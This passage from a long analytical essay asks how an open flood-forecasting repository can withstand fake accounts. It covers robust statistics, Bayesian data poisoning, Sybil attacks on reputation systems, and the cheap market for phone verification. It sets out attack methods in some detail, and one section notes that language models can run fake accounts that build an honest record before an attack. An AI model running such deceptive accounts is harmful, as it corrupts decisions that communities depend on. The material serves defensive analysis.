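No estimator can improve on the median's worst case here. Suppose one river will crest at 5.00 metres and another at 5.19, and honest estimates for each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. The two curves overlap so much that an attacker with a fifth of the reports for each river can make the reports for both follow the same distribution. Any rule must then return the same answer for both rivers, so it is wrong by at least 9.5 centimetres for one of them, which is almost exactly the median's worst shift. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives a matching result for finite samples. When $k$ of $n$ reports are fake, and $k$ is between a fifth and a half of $n$, the median's squared error grows in proportion to $\sigma^2\,[1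 + \ln(n/(n-2k))]$, and no estimator has a better rate.

So premise 2 fails for a coordinated minority, although the damage is bounded and, for a small minority, quite small. A town that builds its levee with half a metre to spare can tolerate a 10-centimetre bias. When nobody is attacking, however, the median is less precise than the mean. On clean, normally distributed data, the median of 157 reports is about as precise as the mean of 100.

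### Experts who may be lying

Many contributions are verdicts or probabilities rather than measurements. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) studies how best to combine yes-or-no verdicts when $k$ of the $n$ experts are hostile, know the truth, see everyone else's report and collude. It assumes that the honest experts are equally accurate but allows any correlation between their errors. It scores a rule by its *regret*, which is the most its loss can exceed that of an ideal reader who sees only the honest reports and knows how they relate to the truth.

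When the loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the best rule is the *truncated mean*, which discards the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest reports and averages the rest. This rule is best only while the hostile share of reports stays below a limit, which depends on the prior and on how informative an honest report is. For the gauge-keepers of the earlier examples, who are right 70 percent of the time about a levee that is as likely to be safe as unsafe, Guo and Kong's formula puts the limit at two-sevenths, which is reached when eight fakes are added to twenty honest keepers.

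That figure matches the earlier finding that an attacker only has to overcome the honest margin. Twenty such keepers split 14 to 6 on average, so eight fakes cancel that margin. The truncated mean's worst-case regret is 0.34 when a tenth of the experts are hostile and 0.40 when a fifth are. At the limit of two-sevenths it reaches 0.50, which the engineer could match by answering "safe" every time. Above that limit, a constant answer is the best rule. Keepers who were right 90 percent of the time would raise the limit to 44 percent. Recruiting more keepers of the same quality would not help if fakes arrived in the same proportion, because the regret depends on the hostile share, not the number of experts.

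Guo and Kong also ran a test with 100 image classifiers, each trained on a different sample of pictures to recognise one class, such as cats. They added two kinds of hostile classifier. The first kind, which Premise 2 describes, answered at random. Against a small number of these, a simple average did better than the rule designed for the worst case. The second kind always contradicted the honest majority. As their number grew, the average got much worse, while majority voting and Guo and Kong's own rule held up well.

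The guarantees weaken when experts report probabilities. Suppose the engineer asks for the probability that the levee is unsound. One expert knows its state and the other honest experts know nothing, but she cannot tell which is which. If the levee is unsound, the informed expert reports 100 percent, the uninformed ones report 50, and a single attacker reports zero. If it is sound, the informed expert reports zero and the attacker reports 100, so the engineer sees the same list. The answer with the best guarantee is therefore 50 percent, however many honest experts there are. With more than two possible states, the attacker needs one fewer account than there are states to have the same effect.

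Some of this difficulty remains even without an attacker. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) studied the same sort of problem with only honest experts. It showed that if there are many experts and the person combining their forecasts does not know their prior, no rule does noticeably better in the worst case than always saying 50 percent. The prior matters because a hundred forecasts of 60 percent are strong evidence for an event if the experts started at 50 percent, but strong evidence against it if they started at 70 percent.

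With two honest experts whose errors are independent, regret under squared error can be held to 0.026, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives a formula that lowers it to just under 0.0226. Guo and Kong show that one hostile expert in the group raises regret back to 0.25. A small panel therefore has the most to lose from a single infiltrator, because a large crowd with an unknown prior already has no worst-case guarantee. These results concern a single question put to forecasters with no known track record, and an aggregator with years of scored forecasts would have more information to use.

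### When most contributors are hostile

If at least half of the reports are fake, no rule can guarantee a single good answer. The attacker can copy the pattern of the honest reports, shifted by a metre, and nothing in the data shows which copy is the original. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that some useful guarantees are still possible if the engineer accepts a short list of answers, at least one of which is good.

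Let $\alpha$ be the honest share. A hostile report can resemble the honest ones, in which case it does little harm, or differ from them, in which case it tends to end up in a different cluster. At most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters can each be as large as the honest group. Charikar and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that works on data with many dimensions. It gives every report its own estimate and requires all the estimates to lie within one small region. Hostile reports can then affect the honest estimates only by distorting the region's shape, and the ones that distort it much are conspicuous enough to remove. The output is a list of roughly $1/\alpha$ candidates (statisticians call this *list-decodable learning*), at least one of which lies within about

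$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

of the truth, up to a constant factor.

Suppose sixty fake accounts join the twenty honest forecasters. Twenty of the fakes submit 2 metres, twenty submit 3.5 metres and twenty submit 50 metres. The honest share is now a quarter, and the engineer gets a list of about four crest heights, one of them near 5 metres. To choose among them, she needs data she trusts for other reasons. The amount she needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a few readings by her own surveyor should be enough.

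The theorem gives decent support to Kaufmann and Leventov's choice to keep rival models side by side. Under a hostile majority, keeping several candidates is right, and a user's own observations can serve as the trusted data. But the theorem requires those observations to come from outside the repository and the honest share to be large enough to keep the list short and accurate. With 1,980 fakes beside the twenty honest forecasters, the list has about a hundred candidates.

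Accuracy is the harder problem. In the example with sixty fakes, the formula gives an error of 87 centimetres before the constant factor, nearly three times the scatter of a single honest estimate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms returned only coarse lists, and that anyone who used a little trusted data to choose from such a list inherited its error. An attacker who reports 4.5 metres is therefore a greater threat than one who reports 50 metres.

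The same three researchers studied ratings in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016). A manager wants to use people's ratings to pick the best items from a large collection, but only an unknown fraction $\alpha$ of the raters is reliable. The rest may collude, knowing exactly how the reliable ones behave. The method looks for large groups of raters with similar tastes and checks each group against a few items the manager has rated personally. Without those personal ratings, the task is impossible once reliable raters are in the minority, because the attackers could rate exactly as the reliable raters do, but with the items shuffled.

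Steinhardt and colleagues prove that neither the manager's work nor each rater's has to grow with the size of the collection. That is attractive for a public repository, but the fixed amounts of work are large. The number of ratings each rater must supply scales as $1/(\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who are reliable, $\beta$ is the share of items the manager wants and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated loss of quality. If a quarter of the raters are reliable, the manager wants the best quarter of the items and the tolerance is 0.1, each rater must supply 2.6 million ratings, with the unstated constant set to one. The manager must supply about 2,000. They suspect that the raters' figure can be lowered, while the manager's is already close to the minimum.

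They also assume that reliable raters err independently. The experiments on shared errors suggest that honest contributors who all use similar language models would break that assumption.

### Steering a posterior with true observations

The attackers discussed so far invent their reports. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) considers an attacker who only deletes or repeats real observations. He knows the data and the statistical model, can make only a limited number of changes, and wants to bring the posterior close to one he has chosen.

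One of their tests used a trial of small loans to 16,560 businesses in Mexico. Before any changes, the estimated effect on profit was −4.71, with a 95 percent interval that just included zero, so a policymaker would have had no reason to expand the programme. Twenty changes, 0.12 percent of the data, raised the estimate to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. In another test, on house prices in Boston, changing about 7 percent of the records cut the estimated value of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8 but barely changed the estimate for a house's age.

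*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) extends the attack from beliefs to decisions. One of its cases is close to the landowner's. A regulator has 152 soil samples from the banks of the Meuse and wants to know whether places that flood often contain more zinc, which might justify restricting building there. The full data give an effect of 0.42, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 samples reduced the effect to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. The deleted samples were not simply the most extreme ones, and a cruder attack that deleted the 20 samples most favourable to the finding worked much less well.

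Their other case was whether to protect a house in Minnesota against radon, a radioactive gas. Using measurements from 919 homes, the model estimated an expected health cost of 2,188, compared with 2,000 for the repair. Deleting seven homes, all in other counties, lowered the health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. Those homes affected the result because the model pools information across counties, which normally makes it more accurate. Naveiro and colleagues deliberately picked a house near the threshold, and the Mexican result was also close to its threshold, so these cases do not show that seven deletions can overturn any conclusion, and one with a wide margin should take far more.

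An append-only repository would stop the landowner from deleting anyone's readings, but he may be able to remove their influence without deleting them. In both papers an attack is a list of weights, one per observation, where zero deletes an observation and two counts it twice. Trust models also assign weights, so if he can get a few well-chosen honest accounts marked down, he has in effect deleted their readings for everyone who relies on those models, even though the readings are still in the record. If his own accounts repost true readings that suit him, those readings count more than once, and checking each reading's accuracy won't reveal the problem.

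Removing duplicates helps only in part. Carreau and colleagues point out that real datasets contain genuine duplicates, and that their attack also works with deletions alone, which are harder to notice. Naveiro and colleagues say that existing Bayesian defences deal with manipulation at the time of prediction, and they leave extending these defences to poisoned data for future work. A defender can still run the attack on her own data to check, before she announces the town's decision, whether removing seven reports would change it.

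### Likelihoods that trust each report less

A Bayesian can also build some caution into the likelihood. One way is *tempering*, which raises every likelihood ratio to a power between zero and one. With a power of one half, two reports count as much as one did before. In the earlier example, where ten fakes outvoted ten keepers, the engineer's probability that the levee was unsafe fell to 0.006. With tempering it would fall to

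$$\frac{(0.7/0.3)^{-6/2}}{1+(0.7/0.3)^{-6/2}} \approx 0.07.$$

That is less overconfident, but it still favors the wrong answer. If she starts from even odds, tempering can't change which answer is more probable. It also weakens honest evidence. Without an attack, the ten keepers would raise her probability to only 0.84 instead of 0.967, and she would need twice as many keepers to reach 0.967.

The other way is a *heavy-tailed* likelihood, which treats very large errors as rare but possible. Under a normal curve, a report pulls the estimate towards itself in proportion to its distance, so the firm's 50 metres pulls 150 times as hard as an honest 5.3. Under Student's $t$ distribution, a common heavy-tailed alternative, the pull rises with distance to a peak and then falls. With four degrees of freedom and a scale of 30 centimetres, a report of 50 metres pulls only a thirtieth as hard as one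 of 5.3, so the firm's junk data has little effect. But the pull peaks 60 centimetres from the estimate, so a landowner who reports 4.4 metres has as much pull as any single report can have.

A heavy-tailed likelihood can also discount a true flood warning. If one keeper upstream is the first to see a surge, her reading looks like an outlier and gets as little weight as a fake would, and taking the median has the same drawback.

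### A rule that extra accounts cannot beat

One line of research reaches a much more favourable conclusion. In *Game of Coding*, Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2024) consider a collector who wants to learn a number from several computers, only one of which is honest. The honest computer's error never exceeds a known bound. An attacker who knows the exact number controls the others and can coordinate their reports. The collector announces a tolerance in advance, accepts the reports only if the highest and lowest differ by no more than that, and then takes their midpoint as the estimate. *Game of Coding* proves that the outcome is the same whether the attacker has one computer or a thousand.

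The proof relies on the rule using only the two most extreme reports. Suppose the attacker's machines send different values. If they all sent whichever of those values was farthest from the truth instead, the collector would accept in the same cases and the error would be at least as large. Many machines therefore give the attacker no advantage over one. If an honest gauge is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres and the collector tolerates a spread of 20, an accepted estimate is never wrong by more than 20, however many accounts the landowner opens. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues note that this protection comes from their rule and not from pooling in general, since extra machines do help an attacker against a plain median.

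Later work has extended the result. According to the overview *Game of Coding* (2026), the worst-case error depends on the number of honest machines, not the number of hostile ones. The 2024 model required the attacker's errors to be independent of the true value, and *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026) drops that requirement.

The theorem works because the collector is allowed to refuse to answer and the attacker wants to avoid a refusal. This fits the paper's main application, blockchain services that pay for accepted reports. It fits a flood repository badly, because the private forecasting firm would welcome a refusal, and a single account reporting 50 metres would cause one every time. The landowner may also be content with a refusal if the town does nothing when it has no forecast. Honest volunteers also occasionally make errors far larger than any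 bound the collector could sensibly announce, and one such error would be enough to cause a refusal.

### Who sets the contamination fraction

If a town must always give an answer, the only guarantees it can get depend on what share of the reports is hostile. The engineer needs that share to work out how far the median may have moved, how many reports to discard before averaging, or how many candidate answers to keep. Guo and Kong find that the regret of the truncated mean grows roughly in proportion to the error in the estimated number of attackers. The engineer cannot work out the hostile share from the reports alone. If twenty accounts report 5 metres and forty report 4, the share could be one-third or two-thirds, depending on which group is hostile.

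Huber's model suits instruments that fail at a steady rate, which an analyst can estimate from experience, but in an open repository the attacker chooses the rate. Against twenty honest keepers, the landowner needs eight accounts to make their yes-or-no verdicts worthless in the worst case, twenty to move a median wherever he likes, and 180 to lengthen a list of candidates to ten. Only a limited number of townspeople will read a gauge, but when accounts are free, robust statistics cannot limit how many the landowner opens.

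## Why identities are hard to count

To limit how many accounts the landowner holds, a repository has to detect when two accounts belong to the same person. It has no direct way to do this, because an account on an open network is usually a cryptographic key that signs messages, and anyone can generate as many keys as they like.

### Testing accounts without an authority

John Douceur of Microsoft Research introduced the term "Sybil attack" in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and asked how a network could defend against it without a central authority to vouch for its members. He assumed conditions that favor the defender, in which every message arrives and nobody can jam the network or break the cryptography. Even then, two accounts can prove directly that they are distinct only by performing a task that one party could not perform alone.

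Douceur considered tests of three resources. The repository can demand replies within a short interval, which tests communication. It can make each account store a large block of unique data and then check random excerpts, which tests storage. To test computation, it can send each account a random number $y$ and demand numbers $x$ and $z$ such that

$$\text{hash}(x\,|\,y\,|\,z) \text{ ends in } n \text{ zero bits}.$$

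A secure hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so the only way to find $x$ and $z$ is trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the work of finding them, but checking an answer takes one step.

All these tests have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. Suppose a volunteer's old phone needs an hour to solve the puzzle and the landowner's computer is forty times as fast. In that hour the landowner can solve forty puzzles and pass as forty people. In general, an attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest participant can present $\rho$ identities.

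The repository must also test all accounts at the same time. Otherwise the landowner can solve the puzzles one after another and collect accounts without limit. Storage is a partial exception, because the repository can keep checking that old accounts still hold their data. But the data must fill most of an honest volunteer's disk, which leaves her little room for anything else.

Vouching doesn't remove these conditions. Suppose the repository admits anyone with vouches from five existing accounts. If the landowner has six times the resources of the weakest volunteer, he can get five accounts through the test and use them to vouch for as many more as he wants. Even an attacker with an old phone can gain many accounts if honest members run their tests at different hours. With 1,000 honest members, he can present a new name to each group of five in turn and finish with 200 accounts, each vouched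 for by five honest people. A system that can tolerate a third of its accounts being hostile could then tolerate only one hostile person in 600.

Douceur concluded that resource tests work only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else simultaneously, and an identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are hostile parties. He judged that no large network could meet these conditions. He also pointed out that some systems implicitly rely on an authority. For example, a network that ties accounts to internet addresses depends on the bodies that allocate those addresses, and a change in their rules can remove its protection.

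### Why an attacker can copy a good reputation

A repository could let people open any number of accounts and then ignore the ones nobody respects. Contributors would rate one another, and a program would turn the ratings into scores. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that this cannot work if the scoring rule is *symmetric*, meaning that it looks only at the pattern of ratings and not at whose they are. Formally, if $F_v(G)$ is the score of account $v$ in a network of ratings $G$, then for every relabelling $\pi$ of the accounts,

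$$F_{\pi(v)}(\pi(G)) = F_v(G).$$

The standard form of PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank Web pages by the links between them, is symmetric in this sense.

In the proof, the attacker copies the whole network. Suppose twenty people contribute to the river repository, with a hydrologist scoring highest and the landowner near the bottom. The landowner opens twenty new accounts, one for each contributor, and has them rate one another exactly as the real contributors do. The repository now holds two identical networks with no ratings between them. Swapping their labels changes nothing, so a symmetric rule must give the copied hydrologist the same score as the real one. The landowner controls that copy, so he now has an account tied for first place. The attack works against every symmetric rule except one that gives everybody the same score.

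Copying a large network takes many accounts, but limiting each attacker to a few would not protect symmetric scores. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger theorem: no symmetric rule can prevent an attacker from gaining rank, even if he may add only one account.

The engineer can break the symmetry by computing scores outward from a *trusted seed*, a small set of contributors she trusts for reasons outside the system. She might start with herself and the hydrologist. The landowner can copy both accounts, but the engineer knows which ones are the originals. Every copy scores zero because no chain of ratings leads to it from the originals.

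One such rule treats each rating as a pipe whose capacity is the strength of the rating. An account's score is the largest flow that can reach it from the seed. Suppose the engineer rates the hydrologist 10, and the hydrologist rates the landowner 3. The landowner can open forty accounts and rate each of them a million, but none can score more than 3, because any flow to them has to pass through him.

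Each fake account can still score 3, though, so the total of their scores can grow without limit, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. If the repository weights each report by its author's score, forty accounts with a score of 3 outweigh the hydrologist by twelve to one. Computing a single flow to all the accounts would prevent this, because the forty would have to share 3 units. But the same would apply to honest keepers, so everyone the engineer knows only through the hydrologist would have to share her 10 units.

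The landowner may also be able to improve his rank by lowering someone else's score. Suppose a keeper scores 4, and 3 of those points come from a rating the landowner gave her. If he withdraws it, she falls to 1 and he overtakes her. Loiseau's slides therefore list the flow rule as protecting an account's score but not its rank, and another rule, PathRank, as protecting both.

Designers are now applying the flow rule to markets where AI agents trade services. *Anduin* (2026) caps a provider's score at the total the buyer has already settled with providers it knows, whatever fake identities report about one another. Because of this cap, many providers may tie at the maximum score. A buyer with no past dealings has a cap of zero, so it can't learn anything about providers from the score.

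### Newcomers pay for everyone's second chance

Seeds limit what unknown accounts can do, but they do not stop a known contributor from cheating and then returning under a new name, which computer scientists call *whitewashing*. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this as a game in which strangers in a large population repeatedly meet at random. Players can cooperate or cheat and can change their names at any time, and they occasionally make mistakes.

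If a group trusts newcomers, a cheat can escape punishment by returning under a new name, so newcomers have to start at a disadvantage. Cooperation can survive if they "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have built a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation. Some loss of cooperation is therefore unavoidable as long as people can easily change names, and every honest newcomer bears it.

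Prost (2026) concludes in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* that a new identity must count for less than a damaged one. Harsher penalties give a disgraced contributor more reason to start again under a new identity. In the river repository, a resident who opens an account on the night she sees water coming through the levee would have to count for less than a keeper known to be careless.

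Dues deter an attacker only if each additional account takes him more money or effort. If an account must file twenty correct gauge readings before it counts, an honest keeper has to make twenty trips to the river, but the landowner can have a script repost her readings, slightly altered, from forty accounts without going there.

Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, which let the group trust newcomers at once but exclude people who cannot afford them. Another proposal was a free name that cannot be replaced. Cryptography can hide which name belongs to whom, but somebody still has to make sure that nobody receives two.

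### Counting friendships

An attacker can easily open a thousand accounts but cannot persuade a thousand strangers to trust him. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) bases its defence on this difference. It starts from a network in which each link represents real trust between two people. The attacker can link his own accounts to each other freely. The links that matter are *attack edges*, which join one of his accounts to an honest person, and he can get one only by winning that person's trust.

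SybilGuard sends *random routes* through this network. For each friend a route could come from, a member picks once, at random, which friend to pass it on to. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. An honest member accepts a stranger if their routes meet.

Ordinary social networks tend to be *fast mixing*, meaning a random walk is soon about equally likely to be on any link. Two honest people's routes therefore usually meet. Routes from the fakes can reach the honest part of the network only over an attack edge, and those that cross the same edge merge. SybilGuard accepts at most one account for each position along a merged route, so it accepts at most as many fakes per attack edge as the length of the route. In a simulated network of a million people, that length was about 2,000.

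*SybilLimit*, a second protocol from the same group (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues), reduced the number of fake accounts accepted per attack edge to about 10 by replacing each long route with thousands of routes of around ten steps. For accepted fake accounts to outnumber a million honest ones, an attacker would need about 500 attack edges against SybilGuard and nearly 100,000 against SybilLimit.

Yu and colleagues also proved that no method of this type can do much better. Suppose an attacker has $g$ attack edges and attaches a small cluster of $c$ fake accounts to each. As long as $c$ stays fixed, the enlarged network mixes as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. A defence that relies only on mixing cannot distinguish those fake accounts from real people, so it has to accept at least a constant number of fakes per attack edge. SybilLimit's guarantee is within a factor of $\log n$ of that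 minimum in a network of $n$ honest members.

To check that real networks mix fast enough, the SybilLimit paper simulates the defence on data from the social sites Friendster and LiveJournal, and on a network of computer scientists linked by joint papers. SybilLimit accepted about 10 fakes per attack edge on the social sites and about 20 among the scientists. But the tests excluded everyone with fewer than five links, on the grounds that a new user should make at least that many before joining. That left out people at the margins of the network, where this kind of defence works worst, and Prost cites later work showing that attacks there defeat it.

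The figure also stayed between 10 and 20 in networks of only 100 people, so even a small town would be vulnerable. The landowner would need only one neighbour who trusts him to get the eight accounts that can cancel out twenty gauge-keepers.

### Most honest users never vote

Even a large repository has this problem, because few of its members will ever look at a particular levee. Yu, Shi and colleagues make this point in *DSybil* about sites that recommend news stories or files, where typically only 1 percent or 0.1 percent of honest users vote on any one item. Suppose an attacker controls 100,000 hijacked computers and the site manages to limit him to one account per computer. The site would still need between 10 million and 100 million honest users for the honest voters on an item to equal his accounts.

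Even with a social-graph defence, an attacker can still cast as many votes as the honest users. In a network of a million people with ten friends each, an attacker who hijacks 1,000 accounts, or 0.1 percent, inherits their friendships and so gains about 10,000 attack edges. Even if the defence works well enough to accept only one fake account per edge, he has 10,000 votes, as many as honest users cast on an item when 1 percent of them vote.

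An attacker can send all his accounts to report on one levee, while honest contributors spread out along the river. Limiting the hostile share of all accounts therefore does little to limit the hostile share of reports on that levee, and the guarantees of robust statistics depend on the share of reports. To address this, DSybil weights each account by how useful its past votes were instead of counting all accounts equally.

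### The price of getting in

Most large platforms require new users to enter a code sent by text message to their phone number. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, describes the market for getting around this check. Sellers receive the code on a number they control and pass it to the buyer, in effect renting out the number for a few minutes. The researchers track daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries and publish them as the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index.

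Verifying an account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain across the platforms during the year to July 2025. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives averages by platform, from 8 cents for Facebook to 12 cents for Amazon, and reports that prices rise before national elections. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". At the American price, the landowner would pay $10.40 to verify his forty accounts.

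In Japan the average was $4.93, about nineteen times the price in the United States, largely because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification. The government's identification rule is another of Douceur's unacknowledged authorities, since the platform benefits from the phone shop's check without doing one itself. Even so, forty accounts at the Japanese price cost less than $200, which would not deter someone trying to sell building plots.

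Computing puzzles cost an attacker even less. DSybil suggests a puzzle that takes each account one minute a week, as a loose limit to back up its other defences. An honest user would hardly notice it, but a week has 10,080 minutes, so one machine running continuously can maintain 10,080 accounts. A puzzle hard enough to limit the landowner to a few accounts would keep a volunteer's phone busy for days, and an attacker with hijacked computers would not even pay for the electricity. Puzzles for humans, such as distorted letters, fail because the attacker can post them on his own website and let its visitors solve them.

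Fees and deposits can stop fakes if they are high enough. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, give an example in which participants share a reward of 10 equally among all accounts, and each account costs 0.1 to open. If the others hold three accounts, somebody with one account earns $10/4 - 0.1 = 2.4$, and somebody with two earns

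$$10 \times \tfrac{2}{5} - 2 \times 0.1 = 3.8.$$

In the same example, profit peaks at 6.8 with fourteen accounts. The fee would have to exceed 1.5 to make even the second account unprofitable, and a fee that high would take more than half of an honest participant's share of 2.5.

In a flood repository, the attacker's reward comes from outside the system, so the designers may not know how high to set the fee. If a reassuring forecast is worth $100,000 to the landowner and ten accounts will produce it, the fee has to exceed $10,000 per account to deter him, which no volunteer would pay to report a gauge reading. A refundable deposit is easier on honest people who have the money, but the attacker gets his deposit back too unless someone can show that his accounts are fake.

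The repository could also make influence proportional to the deposit. Splitting the money among forty accounts would then gain the landowner nothing, but he could buy more influence by depositing more. Prost describes this weakness in Steemit, a social network built on a blockchain, where a vote's influence grows with the voter's stake and can therefore be bought.

Honest people can easily get someone to vouch for them if they already know a member, but it is very hard if they don't. An attacker has to befriend members, pay them for an endorsement or take over their accounts. Prost's proposed system, which nobody has built yet, makes members risk some of their own reputation on each person they vouch for. This makes endorsements harder for attackers to get, but it also gives members a reason to refuse strangers.

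*Proof of personhood* tries to give each human being exactly one account. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each leaves with one online persona that need not reveal a name. If every party takes place at the same hour, nobody can attend two. This comes closer than any computer test to meeting Douceur's conditions, because everyone has one body and the organisers check everyone at the same time. Honest people have to travel to a party and spend an hour there, and some cannot make the journey. The organisers at each site also have to be honest, because they could create personas for people who don't exist.

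An attacker can still pay forty people to attend and hand over their personas. That costs far more than forty text messages, and the sellers can no longer take part themselves. But a scheme that gives everyone an account includes people with no interest in rivers, some of whom would sell theirs cheaply. A stolen account avoids all these entry checks because its rightful owner has already passed them, and it comes with her record and her friends.

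### When software runs the accounts

Running forty convincing fake volunteers used to take a lot of writing, but language models can now do most of it. Prost notes that plausible scientific text now takes almost no effort to produce, which weakens any signal that depends only on content existing. A model can also have every account submit routine, accurate readings for years before an attack.

Prost proposes limits based on human time as a partial answer. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so a reviewer who assesses a 7,000-word paper five minutes after opening it has not read it. Such a limit restricts a bot with one account, but the bot can still open the paper and wait half an hour, and someone with forty accounts gets forty times the allowance. Prost acknowledges that these limits work only if identities are hard to obtain.

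Checking that contributors are human also doesn't suit a repository meant to accept contributions from software. One honest water company might run a thousand Gaia agents, one for each of its gauges. Proof of personhood could establish that a person is responsible for those agents. The repository would then have to attach influence to the owner instead of the agent, so that the company could submit readings from every gauge but have only one reputation. The proof would still not show whether the owner wrote a report, let a model write it, or rented out the credential.

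### What an open repository has to give up

Every limit on fake identities described here relies on something scarce from outside the repository: an authority's word, computing power, money, friendship or a human body. A repository where new names are easy to create therefore can't both limit fake identities and give every new name equal influence. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture more generally that no reputation system can cover every kind of contribution, do without trusted parties and resist Sybil attacks all at once. They have not proved this, but the theorem on symmetric scores proves part of it.

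The same limit applies to Kaufmann and Leventov's trust models. A model that used only the pattern of endorsements inside the network would rate a copied community as highly as the original, so the user has to supply a starting point, such as people she knows or readings she took herself. Two users with different starting points may then get different scores for the same contributor, even though they share a repository. Giving everyone the same starting point would restore agreement, but whoever chose it would be the central authority that Gaia was meant to avoid.

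The repository can keep uploading open if it limits influence instead. Suppose it gives all the accounts that no seed can reach a combined weight of 10 percent. If the accounts within reach are honest and their estimates scatter by 30 centimetres, the landowner can shift a weighted median of flood heights by about 4 centimetres, whether he opens forty accounts or forty million. Honest newcomers share that 10 percent, so each account he opens leaves them with less weight. A resident who sees seepage but has no connections would barely affect the forecast, so the repository should also show her report to a trusted keeper who can go and look. The landowner can still file enough false alarms to keep the trusted keepers busy.

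## What reputation weights can be proved to do

If a repository gives unknown accounts only a small combined weight, honest newcomers need a way to earn more. Under Premise 3, they can do so by building a good record, because trust models learn from each account's record how far to trust it. This works well when outcomes arrive regularly, even if fake accounts vastly outnumber honest ones.

### When every forecast gets a score

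Suppose each account states every evening the probability that the river will pass 4 metres the next day, and the engineer then reads the gauge herself. She gives account $i$ a starting weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and publishes the weighted average of the forecasts, which statisticians call a *mixture*. After each outcome she uses Bayes' rule to update how much she believes each account. She multiplies each account's weight by the probability it had given to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

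She scores forecasts by *log loss*, which is $-\ln p$ when a forecast gave probability $p$ to what happened. A 50 percent forecast always has a loss of 0.69. A 90 percent forecast has a loss of 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't.

Let $P_i$ be the product of the probabilities that account $i$ gave to all the outcomes so far. The probability that the mixture gives to each new outcome is $\sum_j w_j P_j$ with that outcome included, divided by the same sum without it. When the engineer multiplies these daily probabilities together, everything cancels except the last sum:

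$$P_{\text{mix}} = \sum_j w_j P_j \;\ge\; w_i P_i.$$

Taking negative logarithms turns the products into total losses:

$$L_{\text{mix}} \;\le\; L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

This holds for every account at once, whatever the others do. If a million accounts start with equal weights and all but one collude, the engineer's total loss exceeds the honest account's by at most $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$, over any number of days. That is about the loss from twenty forecasts of 50 percent. With a billion accounts, the limit rises to 20.7. If the honest account among the million gives twice as much probability to what happens as the fakes do every day, its weight overtakes all of theirs combined in twenty days.

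*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) proves a close relative of this bound for systems that predict one person's ratings from other people's. If manipulators supply a fraction $r$ of the data and the person has already rated $n$ products, then

$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

When 90% of the data is fake, 23 ratings reduce the distortion to 0.1. The result covers only linear algorithms, but it holds however the manipulators coordinate.

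This is the best case for premise 3. It guarantees that the engineer does almost as well as the best single account, but she might do better by pooling evidence. For the ten keepers who split seven to three, multiplying likelihood ratios gave 97 percent, while averaging their individual probabilities (seven at 70 percent and three at 30 percent) gives 58 percent.

### Spending a good record on one night

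The bound limits the engineer's total extra loss, but an attacker can choose when it occurs. Suppose there is one honest keeper, and the landowner's forty accounts copy her forecast every evening for three years. They then have the same record as she does, so together they hold 40/41 of the weight. One evening the keeper gives a 90 percent probability of high water and the forty accounts all give zero. The weighted average is then $0.9/41$, or 2.2 percent.

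If the flood comes, the engineer's extra loss that night is $\ln 41 \approx 3.7$, the most the theorem allows. The forty accounts lose all their weight and can never add to her loss again, but by then the town has spent the night without sandbags. Log loss counts that night the same as each of the thousand uneventful nights before it.

The landowner's accounts could also keep forecasting the river honestly and lie only about the levee. Weights change when outcomes arrive, and nobody learns whether the levee is weak until high water tests it, so those lies would go unscored until then. The engineer could keep separate weights for levee questions, but they would stay at their initial values in the meantime.

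New accounts cause another problem, because the starting weights must add up to 1 across every account that will ever join. If the engineer gives each day's newcomers half of the total weight, the landowner can fill every day's intake with fakes that give no probability to the truth. The engineer then loses an extra 0.69 a day indefinitely, as much as she would lose by forecasting 50 percent every time.

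She can avoid this by reserving a share of $1/(t(t+1))$ for the newcomers of day $t$, since these shares add up to 1. Until an account joins, she treats it as agreeing with her own forecast, so the bound covers the days when it takes part. But an honest keeper who joins on day 1,000 starts with about a millionth of the weight, or less if fakes join on the same day. This low starting weight is a form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick found unavoidable for newcomers.

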